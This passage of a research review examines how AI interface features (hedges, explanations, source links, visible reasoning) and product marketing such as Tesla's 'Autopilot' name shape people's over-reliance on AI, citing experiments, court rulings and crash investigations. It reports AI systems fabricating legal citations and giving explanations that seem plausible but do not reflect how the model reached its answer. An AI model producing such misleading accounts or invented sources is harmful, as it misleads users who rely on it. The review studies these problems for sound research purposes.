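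People can think less of a brand and plan to boycott it without losing any belief in what its product can do, just as the managers could plan to use less AI without losing that belief. The advertisements seem to have alarmed people because they found the claim of superiority at least partly credible. Someone who refuses to buy the product might therefore still accept its answers too readily if their employer required them to use it.

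## Experiments on how the interface presents the AI

People may read a product description once, but they see the interface every time they ask a question. An answer can come with a name and a friendly tone, confident or doubtful wording, an explanation, links to sources, or a running display of the AI's "thinking". Features that stay the same for every answer, such as a name, work much like an advertisement and don't help people tell which answers are wrong. Those that vary between answers can help with this if they track the answer's quality or make it easier to check.

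### Human-like speech and personas

Designers can make an AI seem more human by giving it a name, a voice or good manners, or by having it say "I". If people already predict an AI's performance roughly as they would a person's, these cues should make them do so more. The assistant called Morgan in Dreyfuss and Raux's 2024 delegation experiment fits this idea, but the experiment measured which kinds of problem people handed over, not whether they accepted wrong answers.

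Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which more human-like language increased both reliance and trust. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI called ShapeBot introduced its reasoning with phrases such as "I think", "ShapeBot thinks" or "ShapeBot knows". Reliance depended on whether the phrase was in the first or third person and on how strongly it stated the claim. Researchers have paid less attention to other human-like cues. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate in their review, one varied a chatbot's politeness and none varied its voice.

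An AI that says "I" can influence people without seeming more human. In September 2023, Kim and colleagues tested a fictional search engine that sometimes expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…"). Participants rated its human-likeness at about 3 out of 5 with either wording, and also when it expressed no doubt. But only the first-person wording clearly changed how often they agreed with it overall. One possible reason, based on research on persuasion, is that first-person messages engage people more. If so, "I" would also make unjustified confidence more persuasive, and Kim and colleagues advise caution about using it that way.

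### Confident and hedged wording

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but…" can help people identify doubtful answers, if it appears mostly on those, or it can simply prompt them to check. Kim and colleagues' experiment isolated the second effect. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. The search engine was wrong on half of the questions. In two of the groups, it hedged a random half of its answers, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

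Overall accuracy was 73% in the group that saw first-person hedges and 64% in the group that saw none. The impersonal group scored 68%, which was not significantly better than no hedges. A further breakdown, which the researchers describe as exploratory, gives these acceptance rates:

| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
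| No hedges, all answers | 89% | 67% | 22 points |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92% | 56% | 36 points |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 48% | 41 points |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 95% | 67% | 28 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 52% | 31 points |

Both kinds of hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Since the hedges were random, the improvement must have come from what people did after seeing them. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Searching worked well for these questions, and a fourth group without AI got 74% right. The first-person group also accepted fewer wrong answers that had no hedge, so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with all answers.

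The gain depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but the AI were right 70% of the time, adding a first-person hedge to a plain answer would leave the average final score almost unchanged, and adding an impersonal one would lower it by between three and four points. Random hedges therefore help only when the AI is often wrong. To help users of a more accurate AI, hedges have to appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

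Language models have some information about how likely their answers are to be correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability that a model assigned to its answer, which users do not normally see, with the probability that people gave the answer after reading the model's explanation. The study used 301 participants and three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o).

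The researchers measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, while people's ratings scored 59% or 60%, so the probabilities contained useful information that the models' explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

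In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their actual confidence. People's confidence closely followed the wording. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's ratings were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation using existing responses, and nobody used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout.

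Although participants were better at judging the AI when its wording matched the model's confidence, they were no more accurate when they answered multiple-choice questions with its help. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions. Hedges are most useful to people who have another way to find the answer, which may be why they improved accuracy for Kim and colleagues' participants, who could search the internet after reading one.

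Ordinary products may not hedge in the right places. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models at the time systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which led people to rely too much on wrong answers.

### Explanations and longer answers

Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer without being asked. These details could help users catch a mistake, because a false claim may contradict the text around it. Or they could just make the answer more convincing.

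In August 2024, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested how explanations and sources affect reliance on AI in an experiment with 308 people (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Each participant answered eight obscure two-option questions with the help of Theta, the fictitious AI that later appeared in the companion-video experiment. Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web, and they were not told the correct answers.

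The last two columns below use the scoring formula from the start of the report. One shows the average final score with Theta's actual accuracy of 50%, and the other shows what it would be if the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Score, AI 50% right | Score, AI 90% right |
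|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5 | 62.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5 | 74.2 |

Discrimination was negative without links because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The rise was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report that the difference was not significant.

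Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. The other ratings in the experiment support this. When Theta gave an explanation but no links, participants rated how well it justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. Explanations also made participants less curious. They wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of wrong answers with neither an explanation nor links, but only 28% of wrong answers with an explanation.

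Length alone can have a similar effect. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. Long ones typically had 115 words and short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and least confident when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, on a measure where guessing would score 50%.

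An explanation can also mislead people about the AI itself. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility* (how coherent it seems to people) from its *faithfulness* (how well it reflects the way the model reached its answer). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024, many took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had worked, but three people who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected the idea.

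Explanations can help people calibrate their reliance on AI, but only if people have a reason to examine them. Gao and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when the task forces people to engage with them, when people have something to gain from engaging, or when reading the explanation seems easier than doing the task. Obscure trivia gives people little reason to examine an explanation, because a reader who has never heard of a fact cannot easily judge a paragraph about it.

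### Source links and contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to answers that had no explanation raised participants' acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered their acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%. This improved discrimination between right and wrong answers by 16 points, a statistically significant change. Blanchard and colleagues propose that sources work by making answers easier to verify. A user with a link can look for the relevant fact straight away instead of first finding a trustworthy page.

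The time participants spent on each answer is consistent with this account. When answers came without explanations, participants spent about 0.9 minutes on a wrong answer without links and 1.4 minutes on one with links. For right answers, links increased the time only from about 1.1 minutes to 1.2. Some participants apparently noticed that a source contradicted Theta and took longer to resolve the conflict. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the links.

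However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. They rejected 37% of wrong answers when they opened a link, 24% when links were available but they opened none, and about 20% when there were no links. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so clicking may not explain the whole gap between 37% and 24%.

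Links can also persuade people who never open them. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible and that their absence was a warning sign. That did little harm in this experiment because the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links might make a bad answer look better. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), a small fact-checking experiment, found that participants who saw retrieved passages were more confident than those who saw only AI explanations, including when their judgements were wrong.

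People also seem to check sources more when someone is watching. In the June 2024 sessions, where participants thought aloud on a video call, they opened sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Checking appeared to help. In 11 cases, participants answered correctly after ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and sources played a part in seven of them. Laboratory studies with an observer may therefore overstate how much citations protect people at home. Asking ChatGPT follow-up questions mostly did not help, and people submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases.

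Contradictions in an explanation can also be a cue that the answer is wrong. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent.

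The contradictions arose naturally and in only three answers, all wrong, so the questions themselves may explain some of the gap. In the later companion-video experiment, which varied contradiction and correctness separately, people were less willing to accept contradictory answers overall. Contradictions therefore help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they occur more often in the wrong ones. This was the case in the explanations that Kim and colleagues collected, where none of the 12 for right answers contained a contradiction. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and point them out to users.

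### Visible reasoning

Many chatbots now work through a problem in text before they answer, and show users that text or a summary of it. Developers adopted this step-by-step reasoning to make the models more accurate, not to help users judge the answers. Reading it could still help users do so, since it may reveal doubts, false starts and missing information. It could also persuade users by resembling a careful person's thinking.

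*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 752 people predicted whether job candidates would be hired. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others, and they knew that the AI could not see it. Participants made their own decision first in every round and earned money for each correct one. Some saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while others watched brief or extensive reasoning appear word by word.

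| Reasoning shown | Agreement when both had the same information | Agreement when the AI lacked a key fact | Gain in accuracy from the extra fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Seeing the reasoning made people agree with the AI more, especially when they had good reason to overrule it. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that visible reasoning makes people rely less on knowledge that the AI lacks. Agreement rates do not show how often the extra agreement was with wrong answers, so the main evidence for this conclusion is that people who saw the reasoning had a smaller gain in accuracy. That may be partly because they had less room to improve, since the researchers also report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds.

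*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants who had finished high school judged answers to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an argument but seldom enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people.

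| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that reasoning displays are "persuasive but not informative" and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted far more right answers than people who saw no reasoning, and no more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments on both sides, and both groups were 60.4% accurate. If the AI had been right more than half of the time, the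 same acceptance rates would have made the full-reasoning group the more accurate of the two.

Chance could account for much of the pattern. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so two groups could easily differ by ten points without any real effect. The clearest changes are in acceptance of right answers, which rose by about 14 points among people who saw the full reasoning or one-sided arguments. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54% to 47% among people who saw both sides, which is promising but needs a larger study.

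Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the AI's reasoning helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer, and 36% when they did not. The published figures imply that 45% of the answers were wrong in the first case and 56% in the second. Unhelpful reasoning was therefore a weak sign that an answer was wrong, and participants reacted to it much more strongly than was justified. They were still more accurate when they found the reasoning unhelpful (67% compared with 56%).

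Seeing a model's reasoning can help people reject a bad answer only if they notice the error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning that sometimes contained errors. Those who spotted an error reported much less trust and agreement than those who missed it, who trusted the model almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound. Omissions were among the hardest errors to spot, perhaps because readers fill in missing steps themselves.

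The case for showing an AI's reasoning is stronger when users can edit it. *CogInstrument* (2026) describes a planning tool that shows the AI's reasoning as an editable diagram of constraints and connections. Users gave its display of reasoning a median trust rating of 5.5, compared with 2.5 for a baseline system, and some said it gave them "a rein on the LLM". Several seldom edited the diagram but used it to check that the AI was still working on the right problem. *Watching AI Think* (2026) cites a similar study in which editable reasoning made people feel more in control and more aware of the assumptions behind a decision. These ratings do not measure whether users accepted fewer bad plans. But in planning, the AI often needs to learn what the user wants, and users can correct its mistaken assumptions about that without specialist knowledge.

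### Displaying an AI's values

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, published in June 2026, showing participants a chart of an AI's supposed values reduced their reliance on the AI. Adding the participant's own values for comparison weakened this effect. The researchers had expected the comparison to strengthen it by helping people understand that the AI could have biases, which they thought would make people rely on it less.

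The comparison may have backfired because it also showed people where they agreed with the AI. The researchers built the chart from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. People who see only the AI's answers learn that it has a point of view, but those who also see their own may find that the two often match, and feel reassured. The result could also be due to chance, because only 36 people saw the comparison.

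The chart lowered reliance among both American and Indian participants, although the Indian participants relied on the AI much more to begin with.

### The case for pleasant, fluent design

Human-like and fluent design makes AI easier to use. People often find "I'm not sure" more intuitive than a probability or an error bar, which even experts misread. In the Theta experiment, adding an explanation to a correct answer raised participants' rating of how much it helped them decide, from 2.6 to 5.1 out of 7. An engaging design also helps prevent under-reliance, because people may abandon a good system if they find it tiresome. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 study, first-person hedges improved accuracy but lowered people's average willingness to use the search engine from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

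Critics of human-like design point out that wrong answers can be just as pleasant and fluent as right ones. *Watching AI Think* cites a loan-approval experiment by He and colleagues in which conversational explanations improved people's understanding and increased their trust, but also increased over-reliance. Critics also worry that human-like design deceives people, weakens their control over decisions and spreads stereotypes.

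Whether it is better to show an explanation with the links depends on how accurate the AI is and how much harm its errors do. If people accepted answers at the rates seen in the Theta experiment, they would do best with both an explanation and links when the AI was right 90% of the time. But if accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, links alone would be better even at that accuracy, because people accept fewer wrong answers when the links appear without a fluent explanation.

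## Case records: driver assistance and legal research tools

Participants in the interface experiments mostly judged trivia, exam questions or advice from a fictional assistant, and their mistakes had little consequence. Some AI products have a fuller public record because companies advertised them, people relied on them with money or safety at stake, and officials ruled on what had happened. Driver assistance has the most extensive record, partly because researchers have also run experiments on how names and briefings affect drivers. The legal profession's record is smaller and consists mainly of penalties for lawyers who filed citations that an AI had made up.

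### What drivers infer from a name

A *Level 2* driving system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Carmakers choose their own names for these systems. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey in which 2,005 US drivers said which activities they thought were safe while a Level 2 system was running. Each driver answered for two product names, picked at random from five. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran the survey and told drivers only the systems' names, according to its *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019).

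Of the people asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its driver assistance system, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. Nissan's "ProPilot Assist" had the second-highest figure of the five names, at 33%. Autopilot also had the highest figure for every other activity in the survey. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap while using it, compared with 3% for the other systems.

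About 800 people answered for each name, so chance cannot explain a 15-point gap. Random assignment also rules out differences between the groups of drivers. The gap must come from the names or from what people already associated with them. Some drivers surely knew that Autopilot was Tesla's system and had heard about it in the news, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of the system's reputation.

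The survey results also include a possible case of underselling. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, because it checks their attention with a camera instead. Yet at most a third of the people asked about it thought hands-free driving would be safe. A buyer who doubted that it was safe might never use the system's main feature.

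Tesla replied that the survey did not reflect the views of its owners or of anyone who had used Autopilot, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds motorists overestimate Autopilot's capabilities; Tesla disagrees*. It also said that it gives owners clear guidance and that the car locks drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they stop paying attention. Tesla was right about the sample, because few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system. The survey measured first impressions, which owners have had the chance to correct. But first impressions matter when people choose or borrow a car, and reading the instructions may not be enough to make owners' impressions accurate.

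AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey often cited alongside this one, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. The survey had no comparison group that heard plainer names, so it can't show whether the names caused this widespread mistake.

### One car under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Jeremiah Singer and James Jenness, 2020) describes a 2019 experiment that tested whether a flattering introduction still matters after people have received full instructions. The 90 participants had never used a Level 2 system, and all of them drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, with its logos covered. Half were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and received material that stressed what it could do and how much work it would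 save them. The other half were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility.

Both versions were accurate and included all the important safety information, but they differed in tone and emphasis. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver sat smiling with her hands behind her head and used both hands to open a bottle of water, while the narrator hurried through the limitations in a flat voice. In the DriveAssist video, she kept her hands in her lap near the wheel. Other participants read a booklet or watched a researcher demonstrate the system on a real road. Everyone then answered questions, drove about 31 miles on a quiet highway with a researcher beside them, and answered many of the same questions again.

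| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after driving that the system does not respond to vehicles beside the car | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after driving that it does not respond to vehicles behind the car | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Time with the system switched on | 92–93% | 92–93% |

All but two of the 90 participants understood that they had to keep watching the road. But before driving, the AutonoDrive group, which had received the flattering version, was more confident that the system would avoid a collision in each of the eight situations described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. Super Cruise is not a collision avoidance system. The group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while using the system.

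These differences in belief are good evidence that emphasis matters even when the facts are the same. The name alone may not explain them, because the wording, the pictures and the presenter's enthusiasm also differed. There was also no neutral briefing, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from raising one group's confidence and how much from lowering the other's. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said that the name made the technology sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group.

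### Whether the drivers relied too much

The AutonoDrive group relied more on the system while driving, but did not necessarily over-rely on it. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so a driver with hands off the wheel and eyes on the road was using it as intended, and none of the five main driving measures recorded where people were looking. The cautious briefing did not discourage people from using the system, since both groups kept it on for nearly the whole drive, although the researchers had asked them to use it as much as they felt comfortable.

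The best test of over-reliance came near the end of the outward journey, when the car reached the edge of its mapped area and handed back control without advance notice. Singer and Jenness treated a response of more than four seconds as too slow, and found no significant difference between the two names (p = 0.22). A fact sheet from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which funded the research, reports that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take five seconds or more, but does not mention that the comparison at four seconds was inconclusive. The full report gives the five-second figures as 23% and 6%, which is only about nine drivers and two. A real effect is quite possible, and the researcher in the passenger seat may have hidden part of it by telling slow drivers to take the wheel.

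The type of briefing had a clearer effect on response times than the name did. People who had watched a live demonstration were the least likely to take over within four seconds, and they kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the booklet group and 49% for the video group. They also rated their training more useful for learning to switch the system on than the video group did. A smooth demonstration may teach people to operate a system while also persuading them that it rarely fails.

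Singer and Jenness summarise an earlier German simulator study, by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), that found a stronger effect on behaviour. Drivers read an introduction that either promoted or lowered trust in a more advanced system, one that lets drivers look away until it asks them to take over. Those who read the trust-promoting version looked away from the road more, intervened less when the car behaved questionably, and were slower to respond and more likely to crash when the system handed back control in an emergency. This is some of the most direct evidence that a description can cause over-reliance, although people may take more risks in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody.

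### Why driving did not correct the overconfidence

Singer and Jenness expected the two groups' beliefs to converge after the drive, and to some extent they did. The groups differed significantly on all eight collision questions before the drive and on three afterwards. They converged mainly because the DriveAssist group became more confident on five of the eight questions, while the AutonoDrive group did not change significantly on any. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly believed the car would slow down for a tight curve if its speed was set too high rose from 27% to 62%.

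The updating model helps explain this. In that model, users kept a false belief because they missed some of the system's errors. On this half-hour drive, the system made hardly any errors because the highway was wide, lightly used and well suited to it. The drivers apparently took that success as evidence about situations the drive had never tested, such as encountering a deer.

Singer and Jenness report that Beggiato and Krems found a different pattern in 2013. They gave 51 people accurate, overstated or understated descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, before three simulated drives over six weeks. The participants' beliefs about the system became more accurate, and those who had read the overstated description ended up trusting it least. In a later study on real roads, the same researchers and two colleagues followed 15 drivers over ten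 trips. Limitations that the drivers had learned about in training tended to fade from their mental models if they never met them on the road. Experience may therefore correct exaggerated claims about faults that drivers meet often, but it may also weaken the effect of accurate warnings about rare faults, which are often the dangerous ones.

### California's ruling on Tesla's marketing

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) also quotes Tesla's website, which said the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when that claim appeared, and still could not at the time of the ruling.

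An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other name at issue to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)).

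Tesla had sued four days earlier to overturn the finding. The company argued that nobody could buy or use either product "without seeing clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous" (Petrow-Cohen, 2026, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*). The AAA Foundation experiment partly supports this argument, because nearly all participants understood that they had to pay attention, even after the flattering briefing. But it also shows that people who understand this can still misjudge which hazards the car will handle. More than half of the AutonoDrive group believed that the system would respond to vehicles beside the car, although they had been told in training that it would not.

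Tesla also argued that the state had never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. An official can decide that a statement is false or misleading by comparing it with the product, but finding out how many people believed it takes a survey. Tesla presented one in the case, and Electrek, a news site sharply critical of the company, says that roughly a third of the buyers surveyed were at least partly confused by the names. "Partly confused" could cover anything from a vague doubt to a belief that the driver could sleep, so the figure is hard to interpret without the survey questions.

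### Who saw the claim

A separate lawsuit depended on how many buyers had seen Tesla's claims. Thomas LoSavio, who paid $8,000 in 2017 for two driver-assistance packages, says Tesla misled buyers with two claims: its statement that its cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving, and chief executive Elon Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. LoSavio also sought to sue on behalf of other buyers, which required him to show that practically all of them had come across the same claim.

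In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that buyers of Tesla's driver assistance package had likely seen the company's hardware claim (*In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, 2025). Tesla does not use traditional advertising or independent dealers, and its Autopilot web page was the main source of detailed information about the package. Judge Rita Lin thought it reasonable to infer that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the package would have read the description first.

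Tesla responded that of the more than 11 million people who visited its site in December 2019, only about 14,000, or roughly one in 800, opened the Autopilot page. Lin gave this little weight because most visitors were not there to buy the package, and the relevant figure was the share of buyers who had read the page. The figures also left out people who used ad blockers and visits to other pages that had carried the claim. But Lin did not accept that buyers generally had seen the prediction of a cross-country drive. Musk has more than 200 million followers on Twitter, yet one of the posts in question drew about 2,300 reactions and another about 300.

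An appeals court overturned the decision on 16 October 2026. The three judges held that the plaintiffs could not show all buyers had been exposed to the hardware claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues. The drivers have since asked the full court to clarify what plaintiffs must prove in such cases (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

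### Why exposure is also a problem for researchers

Researchers who want to know whether Tesla's marketing changed how people drive face the same gap in the evidence. They can find out what the company published and perhaps how its customers drove, but seldom which customers had read what. Comparing buyers with other drivers will then understate the effect of the claim, because some buyers never saw it and some of the others did. If a share *e*₁ of buyers and a share *e*₀ of the comparison group saw the claim, and it changed the behaviour of those who saw it by *d* percentage points, the expected difference between the groups is

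(*e*₁ − *e*₀) × *d*.

Suppose that for every 100 drivers who see the claim, an extra 20 use their phones at the wheel because of it. If 30% of buyers saw the claim, and 15% of the comparison group heard it from friends or the news, phone use would differ between the groups by only three percentage points. A study would need about 44 times as many drivers to detect a difference of three points as to detect one of 20. A smaller study might well find no difference, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the claim was harmless.

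Identifying the people who read the page would not solve the problem, because they chose to read it and may already have been keener on self-driving cars or more careful about large purchases. Asking buyers what they remember could also mislead, since someone who feels cheated has more reason to recall a broken promise than someone who is happy with the car. Buyers also hear different things in person. Singer and Jenness cite a 2017 study in which researchers posed as customers at dealerships for six brands around Boston and found that many salespeople described safety systems inadequately or inaccurately.

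Wide exposure to a claim helps a class action but makes the claim's effect harder to measure. If every buyer had seen the hardware claim, the plaintiffs would have had their common experience, but researchers would have had no unexposed buyers for comparison. Lin also reasoned that videos, news articles and word of mouth would have reinforced the company's message for people who missed the exact words. That is plausible, and if so, those people would not be a truly unexposed comparison group either. Experiments with randomised product descriptions avoid these problems because the researchers decide who reads which description.

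Researchers can't isolate the effect of Tesla's withdrawal of the name "Autopilot" by comparing new owners in California with new owners elsewhere. According to Electrek, Tesla had already dropped Autopilot as a separate product throughout the US and Canada in January 2026, and it switched Full Self-Driving from a one-off purchase to a monthly subscription at about the same time. Any change in how new owners drive could therefore come from the name, the product or the kind of customer who pays by the month. People also have better reason to believe that a car can drive itself, since Waymo was running fully driverless taxis in ten cities by February 2026, and this may make it harder for owners to remember that their own cars can't.

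### What crash investigations can show

Crash records contain evidence of how people behaved, which advertising cases lack. In March 2019, a Tesla drove under the side of a lorry's trailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The federal National Transportation Safety Board made preliminary findings that Autopilot was on and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. The board had earlier named over-reliance on Autopilot as a factor in another fatal crash. One of its members, Christopher Hart, added that drivers might conclude from the name "Autopilot" that they did not need to pay attention.

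Hart's explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to test by investigating one crash. The driver might have stopped watching because of the name, or because of months of trouble-free driving, a phone call or tiredness. Participants in the AAA Foundation's study grew more confident after just 31 uneventful miles, including those whose briefing had stressed the system's limits. A jury verdict about one crash also cannot show what most drivers believed, although Electrek treats a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash as proof that drivers were misled.

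Crash records are also a selective sample, because they include people who relied on the system when it failed but not the far larger number who took over in time. They therefore cannot show how often drivers rely on a system when it performs well or when it performs badly. They also rarely show under-reliance. IIHS's president, David Harkey, has said that current automation could improve safety. If so, some crashes happen because a driver distrusted a useful system and left it off, but investigators would have little reason to record too little trust as the cause.

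### Fabricated citations in court

A lawyer who asks a language model for supporting cases may get a convincing name, court and date for a case that never existed. Blanchard and colleagues note in their review that courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filing documents with such citations. The courts have treated these filings as a professional failure to check sources, not as excusable errors by a tool.

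These cases are stronger evidence of over-reliance than most experiments. The output was certainly false, the lawyer submitted it to a judge, and lawyers have a duty to be accurate and look up cases routinely. High stakes and expertise are evidently not always enough to make people check, though some of the lawyers may have tried. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between attempting to verify an answer and succeeding, and a lawyer who asks the same chatbot whether a case is real has only attempted it.

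We can't tell from the penalties why the lawyers trusted the output. They may have believed an advertisement, but they may also have been short of time, followed a colleague's recommendation or already had a run of correct answers from the tool. We also can't tell how common the problem is. The record omits lawyers who catch an invented case before filing, as well as those who waste hours because they refuse to use a tool that would have helped. A rise in penalties could mean that lawyers are checking less, but it could also mean that more of them use AI or that judges and opponents have become better at spotting its mistakes.

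Legal research tools can reduce the risk by searching a database of real cases and having the language model write its answer from the results. Blanchard and colleagues say this approach, called *retrieval-augmented generation*, can ground answers in verified sources if properly designed. It is also an attractive selling point for companies, and even an accurate claim about it could mislead. Suppose a tool cites only real cases but sometimes misstates what they decided. A lawyer who has heard that it never invents cases might reasonably stop checking whether they exist, and then also stop reading them.

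To test for this directly, researchers could give lawyers the same tool with and without the claim, plant in its output some real cases that do not support the point, and count how many end up in the finished document. They should also count how many sound citations the lawyers throw out, because a lawyer who distrusts all of the tool's output gains little from using it.

### The Air Canada chatbot

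In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the chatbot on an airline's website gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from this case and the lawyers' penalties that responsibility seems to depend on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, and that merely disclosing that the AI could be wrong may do little to protect an organisation.

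The case is weak evidence about how claims of AI capability affect reliance, because the customer could have believed the chatbot without having heard anything impressive about AI. The chatbot appeared on the airline's website, where people expect to find the airline's rules. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a company's branding may make it harder for users to judge how far to trust an AI, but they note that researchers have barely studied this.

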